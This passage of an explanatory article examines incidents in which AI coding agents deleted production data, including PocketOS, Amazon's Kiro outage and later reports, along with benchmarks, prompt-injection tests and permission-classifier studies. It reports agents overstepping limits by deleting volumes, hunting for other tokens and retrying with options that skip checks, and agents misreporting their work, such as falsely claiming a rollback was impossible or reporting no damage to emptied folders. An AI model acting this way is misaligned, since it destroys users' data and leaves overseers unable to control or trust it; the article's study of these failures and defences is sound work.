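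Crane also wants destructive requests to need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, for example by text message or email. This would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, but it would also stop every script that creates a temporary volume for a test and deletes it an hour later. Railway could require the confirmation only for volumes attached to a production service and rely on the delay for the rest, so that approvals stay rare enough for people to read them.

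### Three days without the data

Railway stored its ordinary volume backups, which were snapshots, in the volume itself. Crane quotes the company's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", though he complains that Railway buried this warning. PocketOS's newest recoverable copy was three months old.

On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and PocketOS's customers had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the database, although the payment company was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

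On Monday 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the restoration was apparently complete. Many people shared Crane's first post, which says three months of records were lost, but the records were missing for about three days.

Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. He does not say which copy Railway used. Crane's description was still reasonable when he wrote it, because a customer cannot use a backup if the provider's website no longer shows it and the provider's staff cannot confirm that it exists.

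PocketOS could recover from either of two copies. One was available within about a day but was three months out of date, and the other was apparently complete but took three days. Nobody had told Crane to expect the second. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well as volumes, and according to its list of releases, it added point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL databases on 15 May.

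Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and much of his criticism is fair, but PocketOS could have limited the damage itself. A nightly export to another provider, under a credential the agent could not reach, would have kept the loss to less than a day's data even if Railway had recovered nothing.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, that he had never asked it to delete anything, and that "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a written confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong.

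The model generated the reply from an input that now included the project's rules, the deletion and a question about why it had happened. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely continuation of such a conversation. The model had no record of the computation that had produced the command. Its explanation may be right, but its candid tone is not evidence either way.

The Replit case gives a reason to be cautious about an agent's account of its own actions. Lemkin's agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, which Lemkin tested and found to be false. It also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this, although nobody could test it.

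The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands. The rule concerns git, the program that programmers use to track changes to their code, and its examples are all git commands. Crane presents it as a safeguard that failed, but its wording did not cover a request to delete a volume at a hosting company. Although a sensible person would see that the rule's purpose applied, PocketOS was relying on a model to extend the rule to that case.

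The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. Railway's sample code treats the volume and the environment as separate values, and the agent's request named only the volume, so a request meant for staging could plausibly have reached production. An investigator could treat the agent's reply as a lead and check it against Railway's records, which would show what happened.

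To find the cause, somebody would have to repeat the task many times in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the rules, the mismatch and the token, and count the deletions. Even if the agent deleted nothing in 300 runs, its true deletion rate could be as high as 1%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of deleting nothing.

Crane expected critics to say he should have used a better model. He answers that he used the best one on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project, and concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants the limits built into the API and the tokens instead. His conclusion depends only on what the token permitted and what Railway's API did with the request, so it holds without the confession.

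Limits in the agent's own software can help, but they need testing like any others. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying a production environment, but these did not stop the request to Railway. Such a filter has to recognise a deletion in any form, and this one was a web request, which agents also use for many harmless purposes. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves. A user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement about PocketOS from Cursor or Anthropic.

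### Can an agent still "go rogue" on Railway?

Railway wants agents to use its MCP server instead of the raw API. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The server offers a fixed list of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that because of this "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

The fixed list does remove some dangers. Railway's later documentation of the server lists no tool for deleting a volume directly, so an agent with only these tools could not have sent the request that deleted PocketOS's volume. With OAuth, users can also choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and its tokens expire quickly.

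But an agent could perhaps delete a database another way, by combining two of the server's listed tools. Railway users can collect changes, including the removal of a database, and apply them together. One tool passes requests in ordinary language to Railway's own agent, which can prepare such changes, and another applies whatever changes are waiting. The documentation does not rule this out, although the 48-hour delay should still make the deletion recoverable.

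The safeguard against destructive actions is a request for confirmation, but it depends on the client, the program in which the user runs the agent. Anthropic's page about using Railway with Claude says that destructive actions require explicit confirmation. Railway's documentation says more precisely that the server marks these actions as destructive, and "clients that respect these hints will prompt for confirmation". If the client ignores the marks, or the user has switched off its prompts, the user won't be asked to confirm the action.

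Railway also offers a version of the server that runs on the user's own computer, and that version does have a tool for removing volumes. The tool shows a preview and then requires the value "confirm: true". An agent that can call the tool can presumably supply that value too, so the confirmation helps prevent an accidental call but doesn't stop an agent that plans to delete the volume.

The documentation gives two more reasons to doubt the claim. The server does not accept project tokens, the narrowest kind, and by default it uses the login of the person running it. Railway also advises customers to avoid using the server with critical environments where possible, which suggests that the company sees some risk.

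The larger problem is that giving an agent safe tools does not take away its other tools. Nobody had told the agent at PocketOS to use the raw API. It could run commands on a computer that had a powerful token on its disk, and installing Railway's MCP server would not have changed that. Abdelwahab's claim is therefore close to true only for an agent that has no other tools and no access to stored credentials, and the customer has to enforce those conditions.

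### Reports from July 2026 onwards

Similar accounts have appeared since, though most rely on a single person's post. In July, a developer wrote on Reddit that they had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent ran Prisma, a program that compares versions of a database's structure using a "shadow" database, which it clears first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma cleared all 22 tables and rebuilt them from outdated files, which lacked two of the tables. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources. In 2010, GitHub's tests destroyed its production database in much the same way.

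In September another Reddit user reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored elsewhere on the disk appear inside another folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. The agent also ruined the project's git history, and there was no copy on another machine.

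A developer named Cook said that Claude Opus 5.5 had deleted the contents of his system disk, possibly because of a syntax error in a command. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that he recovered about 98% of the data from daily backups. He had turned off permission checks so the agent could work for hours without him. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that an automatic checking mode would very probably have blocked the deletion.

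In an October report, a user said that Claude Code had deleted 116 GB of personal files and projects over 50 minutes while trying to clear temporary files. The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion continued, according to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026). The agent then checked that the main folders still existed and reported no damage, although the folders were empty. If this account is accurate, a small loss became a large one because the stop button did not stop the running command.

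The same month, a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a television season. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* cites a newspaper whose sources blamed an agent with access to the company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but editors must re-edit the season, and TV4 has moved the broadcast from November to 2027.

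In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said Claude had deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes while updating page numbers. He got them back from Dropbox, a service that keeps copies of files online, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* in Tom's Hardware.

| What was lost | Status of the report | Defence that limited the loss, or would have |
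|---|---|---|
| A website's database, July | One Reddit post, unverified | A credential that could only read production |
| 48,218 project files, September | One Reddit post, since deleted, unverified | A copy of the project on another machine |
| Cook's system disk | His own account, unverified | Daily backups, which he had |
| 116 GB of personal files, October | One user's report on GitHub, unverified | Permission to delete only inside the project's folder |
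| A television season's edit, October | TV4 confirms the loss, but the agent's role is disputed | A tested, independent backup |
| Baude's notes, November | His own account, under his name | Online copies, which he had |

These reports cannot show how often agents delete data, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. According to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, researchers at the security company Cyera did a broader count, reviewing 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and finding 344 that concerned companies. They confirmed real damage in 137, of which 65 involved deleted data. These figures count published reports, so they don't measure the rate per agent or per task either.

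Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Like Google's estimate for Zero Touch Prod, this was made in hindsight, and it assumes that people would read what they were confirming. Cook switched such checks off because they interrupted the work. Sergei Zhitinsky, the founder of a technology company, suggests in the same article that the agent should gather information and prepare a plan, a person should approve it, and a separate program should carry it out. The agent then needs no credential that can delete anything, and the person reads one plan instead of a prompt for every command.

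## Amazon's Kiro outage: user error or AI error

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro played a part in an outage at Amazon, which the company blamed on user error. Amazon had built the agent, employed the engineer using it and owned the system that failed. When PocketOS lost its database, by contrast, its founder could blame two other companies, the one that sold him the agent and the one that stored his data.

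The agent was Kiro, which Amazon had launched that July, and the system was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The outage was small and apparently destroyed no customer's data, so it is mainly useful as a case about assigning blame.

### What both sides accept

The Financial Times first reported the outage on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

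Both sides agree only that Cost Explorer failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, that the engineer was using Kiro and had more permissions than intended, and that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon conceded the use of AI when it said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
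| Kiro's action | It deleted and recreated the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Main cause | Engineers let an agent act without intervention | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same trouble with any tool |
| Second incident | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, had contributed to an earlier outage | The incident did not happen within AWS |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. The deletion is harder to settle because, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon's statement did not address it. AWS published long accounts of its S3 and DynamoDB outages but kept its post-mortem of this one internal, so outsiders can't check what the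 engineer asked Kiro to do or why the recovery reportedly took so long.

### How an agent can escape an approval rule

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

An agent that inherits permissions typically runs its commands with the engineer's own credential, so the server cannot distinguish the agent from the engineer. A company's release tool may require a colleague to approve every change before it goes into production. If the engineer's credential can also change production directly, changes made that way skip the approval. The engineer may never make changes that way, out of habit or because colleagues would object. An agent that has to fix a fault may use whichever route works, and the system would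 allow it because the credential permits both.

This plausibly explains what happened at AWS, but the engineer's role may instead have been exempt from approval altogether. In either case, the rule relied on something the system did not enforce.

Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before any action. But the engineer who gave it the task also answers the request, so no second person has to approve the action. That engineer may also make the same mistake as the agent about what a command will do. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that they had switched the prompts off or approved certain actions in advance. Amazon did not say which settings they used.

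A company can close this gap by giving the agent its own identity and, under the principle of least privilege, only those of the engineer's permissions that the task needs. The logs then show which commands came from the agent, and the company can write separate rules for it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, went further and told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all. That restriction would have stopped a direct deletion by either a person or an agent. Google's Zero Touch Prod is based on the same idea.

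AWS's remedy, "peer review for production access," could mean two things, so it is unclear how much it would help. If a colleague reviews each change, they have a chance to notice that the plan includes deleting a live environment. If a colleague only approves a period of access, as with Google's temporary roles, an agent can still delete the environment once the engineer has access.

### "Any developer tool" and the question of likelihood

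Amazon's best argument is that the same issue could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. This is surely true of the permissions, because a role that lets an agent delete an environment also lets a person delete it. Narrowing the role protects against both, so it was the right first fix.

However, two operators who could both cause an accident may not be equally likely to cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer with this role would delete the whole environment to fix a minor fault once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent once in 100. Over 200 repairs, the chance of at least one deletion is about 2% with the engineer and 87% with the agent. Both accidents require the misconfigured role, but in this example a company that gives the work to agents makes a deletion far more likely without changing the role.

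Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but nobody outside the company knows the rates. Two incidents don't refute Amazon's statement. If agents made 30% of changes and were as safe as people, about 30 of every 100 outages would still involve an agent. The Financial Times was writing about AI, so it had no reason to count the outages in which AI played no part. To test its claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would have to compare outages per thousand changes with and without agents, for tasks of similar difficulty.

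### Who set the permissions?

Amazon's explanation contains two diagnoses. "User error" points to a person, while "misconfigured access controls" points to the system.

Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", but did not say who had granted them or who had expected narrower ones. In most large companies, administrators assign roles, and an engineer may not know everything their role allows until something goes wrong. An administrator can list the role's permissions at any time. If the engineer had set up the role, they would bear more of the responsibility, but AWS would still have to explain why one person could grant themselves permission to delete a production environment.

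The engineer may also have been wrong to let an agent work on a production system unsupervised. The senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". But if that employee could foresee them, the managers who decided how engineers would use the tool could too.

How a company labels the cause affects what it fixes. After a "user error" it would retrain the engineer, but colleagues with the same role could still make the same mistake. After finding "misconfigured access controls" it would search for other roles with too many permissions. A company that concluded "AI error" might replace the model or rewrite its instructions, and leave the role unchanged for the next agent or engineer. Blaming the agent and blaming the user are both examples of what Reason called the person approach, because in each case the company blames whoever issued the command.

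After the outage, AWS added peer review and staff training, which was a better response than its claim of user error. The Decoder argued that adding these safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with that claim. Companies should add safeguards after an accident, and doing so doesn't amount to admitting fault. But the change does show that AWS, not the engineer, had the power to require peer review before the December outage.

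### User, employer and vendor

Three parties can contribute to an accident like this. The user decides what to ask of the agent and how closely to watch it. The employer decides what the user's credential can do and which changes need approval. The vendor decides how the agent behaves by default, including whether it inherits all of the user's permissions. It makes sense to hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled, if it could have known their risks.

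Sometimes the user deserves most of the blame. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live system, including years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish. He was in effect his own employer, so he could have restricted the agent himself.

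The Amazon engineer's employer was also the vendor. Calling the outage "user error, not AI error" clears the vendor at the expense of an employee whose permissions were the employer's responsibility. AWS also told The Decoder that "Kiro puts developers in control" and that users need to configure what it can do, which implies that a company that buys Kiro would be at fault for a similar accident. That division of responsibility is fair if the safe configuration is the default and easy to understand, but less fair if the quickest way to get work done is to let the agent use all of one's own permissions.

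### What Amazon, its employees and the press stood to gain

GeekWire notes that Amazon sells these agents to its cloud customers, so stories about outages caused by AI are particularly unwelcome. Customers know how to fix a misconfigured role, but they have reason not to buy an agent that deletes a live environment. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, argues that Amazon tried harder to defend AI's reputation than its engineers'. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) says he cannot recall AWS previously demanding in public that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. His argument concerns Amazon's priorities, and Amazon's correction could still be accurate despite its commercial interest.

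The newspaper's sources may have had motives too. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October while pressing the remaining staff to use AI. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the company aimed to have 80% of developers use AI for coding at least once a week. Employees who disliked the policy had a reason to tell a journalist about its failures, though they were also best placed to see them.

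The press was interested in the outage because an AI agent was involved. Without the agent, a misconfigured role that interrupted a spending dashboard in one Chinese region probably would not have spent seven hours at the top of Techmeme, a widely read technology news site. Headlines also made the outage sound larger than it was. Readers could take Engadget's headline, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, to mean that all of AWS had failed, when hundreds of other services kept working.

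### The retail outages of March 2026

Less than three weeks after the first dispute, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. On 5 March customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the previous year. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Whoever deleted it may have been trying to hide the cause or correcting a hasty draft.

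Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon added that its own systems had let a mistake by an engineering team spread further than it should have. This reply is much closer to the principle than the February statement, because in it Amazon accepts that the size of the loss depended on the system.

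The wiki was a latent condition, like the setup guide that contained production passwords. An engineer who opens an old page may notice its date or an obsolete name, but an AI tool's summary can leave these out. Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but the new guidance is only an instruction and can become outdated as the wiki did.

The sharpest disagreement was about approvals. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the Financial Times's report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *'Proceed with caution'*. It also said publicly that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

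Both accounts may be partly true. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting, wrote that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to documents CNBC obtained. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of about 335 critical systems. If that rule covered every change, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while requiring more approval than before.

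A sign-off rule for all changes to critical systems would also be easier to enforce. The reported rule works only if someone knows that a change is AI-assisted. When an agent uses an engineer's credential, the system may be unable to distinguish the agent's changes from the engineer's, and an engineer in a hurry has a reason not to mention the AI. The reported rule might not have covered the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, because the tool gave advice but wrote no code.

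Senior engineers would also need time to review changes. If each one reviewed five AI-assisted changes a day from each of six colleagues, at 15 minutes a change, reviewing would take seven and a half hours a day. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If agents speed up writing but not reviewing, each change gets less attention unless the company slows the writing down or automates some checks.

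A target for how much engineers use AI gives them a reason to hand over work they would otherwise do themselves. In October 2026 Amazon revised its guideline for the role of software engineer. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explained that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer uses. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes the change as putting results for customers ahead of the amount of AI use. Under such a guideline, an engineer who decides a production repair is too risky for an agent should have less to fear from doing it by hand.

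## Where an AI agent differs from a junior developer

The principle can be extended to AI by treating a coding agent like a new junior developer, who is capable but doesn't know the system yet and will sooner or later break something. The comparison works well for defences that act on commands or keep copies of data. A database that requires permission for delete commands rejects them from anyone who lacks it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API treated the request that deleted PocketOS's volume like one from a customer's script, and Railway has since added a 48-hour delay that covers both. William Baude's Dropbox copies would have been equally useful if he had deleted his lecture notes himself. The backup of the Swedish television season failed, so its editors have to recut it whether an agent or a person wiped it.

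The comparison is a poorer guide to how often an operator will make mistakes and what it will do when a control blocks it.

### Fewer errors per command, more errors in total

A script repeats commands that somebody wrote and perhaps reviewed, while an AI agent keeps composing new ones, and any of them could be wrong. Speed alone does not separate agents from older software. The agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files took 103 seconds, but an ordinary script could have been as quick, and Atlassian's deletion script had finished before anyone connected it with the first complaint.

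Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 50 commands a day on live systems, 250 days a year, and that one in 100,000 destroys something. That makes one destructive error every eight years. Now suppose that an agent has a hundredth of the developer's error rate but runs a thousand times as many commands. It errs ten times as often:

*1/100 × 1,000 = 10*

The agent therefore makes 1.25 destructive errors a year, and the chance of at least one in a year rises from about 12% to 71%.

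The agent may still be the better choice. If a thousand times the commands did a thousand times the useful work, each piece of work would carry a hundredth of the risk. But many of an agent's commands are probably searches and retries, so the risk per piece of work probably falls by less than that. A manager who looks only at the error rate per command will conclude that the agent is a hundred times safer and needs fewer restrictions, even though it makes more errors in total. A company that never tests its backups might avoid trouble with one error every eight years, but it will soon need those backups if there is more than one a year.

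### Any credential within reach

A junior developer who lacks permission for something will usually ask a colleague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that got an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and other settings for different tokens. The agent at PocketOS also searched for a token and found one. In another incident from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

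People sometimes borrow a colleague's password, but they normally know that this breaks a rule and that somebody may find out. For an agent, trying another credential can be just the next step in solving the problem.

When estimating how much damage a person could cause, a company can reasonably start with the permissions it has issued for the job. For an agent, it should count every credential the agent can read on the machine where it runs, including forgotten ones in unrelated files. A token limited to staging gives little protection if the agent can also read an administrator's password.

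The obvious remedy is a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains only what the task needs. Anthropic says sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Many users will therefore be tempted to run the agent on their ordinary computer, which holds their own credentials.

### Doing more than the user asked

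Abdelwahab argues that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift. Several research groups have tried to measure how often this drift leads to harm.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on harmless requests that they could complete using only actions the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another looks old and holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the credentials file.

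The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The researchers recorded each agent's commands and compared the files before and after each run. They then applied fixed rules to determine whether the agent had exceeded its task, by changing something without authority or reading sensitive files. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent exceeded its task, for three models tested in all four products. The last column gives the share of tasks completed.

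| Software around the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond its task in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to its practice of asking before it continues. Even with this extra caution, OpenHands completed the most tasks. A company that can't change a model can still choose or configure the software around it.

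These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. A person who rechecked 50 runs found that about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario. The researchers also ran the agents without the permission checks that some of these products offer.

Telling an agent what it may do makes it less likely to exceed its task, but it is unclear by how much. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never exceeded its task when the request spelled out the permitted scope, but did so 17.1% of the time when the request did not. With Sonnet 4.6, leaving out the scope raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points.

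How often agents delete files that nobody asked them to delete depends heavily on the type of work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the files in real software projects before and after an agent's run. When the task was to write code, agents made unrequested deletions in at most 0.5% of runs. When the task was to move or remove files, two agents running GPT-5, a model from 2025, did so in 16.5% and 24% of runs. Some of these tasks required a deletion, so in some of the runs counted as errors the agent may have deleted the wrong file, a mistake that people also make.

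Do and colleagues argue that the remedy is to change the agent's tools rather than improve its prompts. Their kit cut misbehaviour of all kinds by 52% in one agent and 32% in another. But because it combines new tools with written guidelines, these figures don't show how much the tools contributed.

In *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), leading agents completed 95% of 150 tasks but completed only 37% without causing a particular harm. In one example, the user wants a script that adds one file's contents to another and can safely run twice. The agent prevents duplication by emptying the source file, which the user hadn't asked it to change. The script passes its test, so the user has no reason to look for damage.

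These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers reworded tasks up to five times until an agent did the harm, collected 1,046 cases where this worked, and kept the 150 best. The study does show that finishing a task is poor evidence that the agent did it safely. A manager who judges a junior developer's work by whether it passes its tests would need to check more than that for an agent's work.

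All these results cover only agents. Until somebody gives junior developers the same tasks, nobody can say whether agents do worse, or by how much. Abdelwahab says an agent that makes a mistake tends to carry on, whereas a person stops and asks for help. The agent that emptied a user's folders in October did carry on, but Tom's Hardware reports that Baude's agent told him it had deleted his files and had not restored them, and asked whether he could recover them from Dropbox.

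### Memory and punishment

A developer who has wiped a production database is unlikely to forget it, but an agent normally starts its next session with no memory of the accident unless somebody has recorded it where the agent will read it.

An agent can also lose an instruction during a session. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a reported incident in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. She believed the agent had lost her instruction when it summarised its long conversation history, as agents do to save space.

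A company can record past incidents in a file of project rules, but those rules are instructions, which an agent may not follow. Changing the system itself, for example by removing a permission after an accident, is more reliable. This was already good advice for human teams, because the person who remembers an accident eventually leaves.

A company also cannot punish an agent, which has no job, licence or savings to lose, and a threat in the prompt is only more text. This makes little difference for slips, which punishment does not prevent in people either. It matters more for shortcuts, because fear of the consequences may stop a person from using somebody else's password. An agent that exceeds its task often does so by taking this kind of shortcut.

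Training can partly replace deterrence. The AI company OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user had edited the files the models were working on. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. But only the company developing the model can train it this way, before release, and a customer whose data the agent has deleted can at most stop using it.

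### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or file as parts of the same text. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the page or file, a technique called prompt injection. If it works, the agent carries out the attacker's instruction with the user's permissions.

Text can trick an AI agent, just as a fraudulent email can trick a junior developer. But an agent may read thousands of pages a day, which gives attackers more chances, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others.

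Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 planted attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks risky actions before they run. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with an automated reviewer and 19.03% with full access.

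Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results appeared. The 720 attempts are also not independent if repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way. In that case, a model that fell for 4% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 72. Even so, the results suggest that developers can make this attack much harder. A company should still assume that an attack will occasionally succeed, and limit what the agent could then reach.

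### People approve almost everything

Because agents do more than they were asked and can follow planted instructions, many products ask the user for approval before running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of these requests, and in August it reported 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because users who approve 97% of commands could be rejecting exactly the 3% that are harmful. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used a coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, and the testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring.

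Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not fall as sessions went on.

The testers had no data of their own at stake, so a developer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But Claude Code users' settings suggest fatigue too. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

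People are much more critical when there is less to read. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be objecting to the design rather than to any danger, but they are reading the plans. This supports reserving approval for a few important decisions, as Google does for irreversible commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

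The classifier does less well on real mistakes than on the obvious dangers in the experiment. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted while trying to help employees, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

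### A second reviewer with the same blind spots

Adding a second reviewer seems an easy way to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of dangerous commands and their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

*0.10 × 0.10 = 1%*

But suppose the second reviewer is a similar model, which misses 80% of the commands that the first one missed. The share is then

*0.10 × 0.80 = 8%*

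The 80% figure is invented, but two models can easily make the same wrong assumption. Fortune (2026) quotes David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review software, describing code from an AI assistant that looked valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have crashed the production database. A second model with the same wrong information would probably have missed the problem.

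Human reviewers can also share a misunderstanding, as Atlassian's did. But two colleagues have different experience, while two copies of a model have had the same training.

Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by showing its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. In tests, the classifier performed worse when it was also given these explanations and the results of earlier commands. But the classifier is itself a Claude model, so it may still miss some of the same mistakes the agent does.

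In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. The remaining 110 got past both, so the combined miss rate was 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16. Even a person and a model, then, tended to miss some of the same commands. But the testers added so little mainly because they caught few dangerous commands overall.

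A better second check would use information unavailable to the first. Anthropic now gives the classifier the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. A simple program that checks whether another complete copy of the data exists would be even more independent, because it does not rely on how anyone interprets the request.

### One correction reaches every copy

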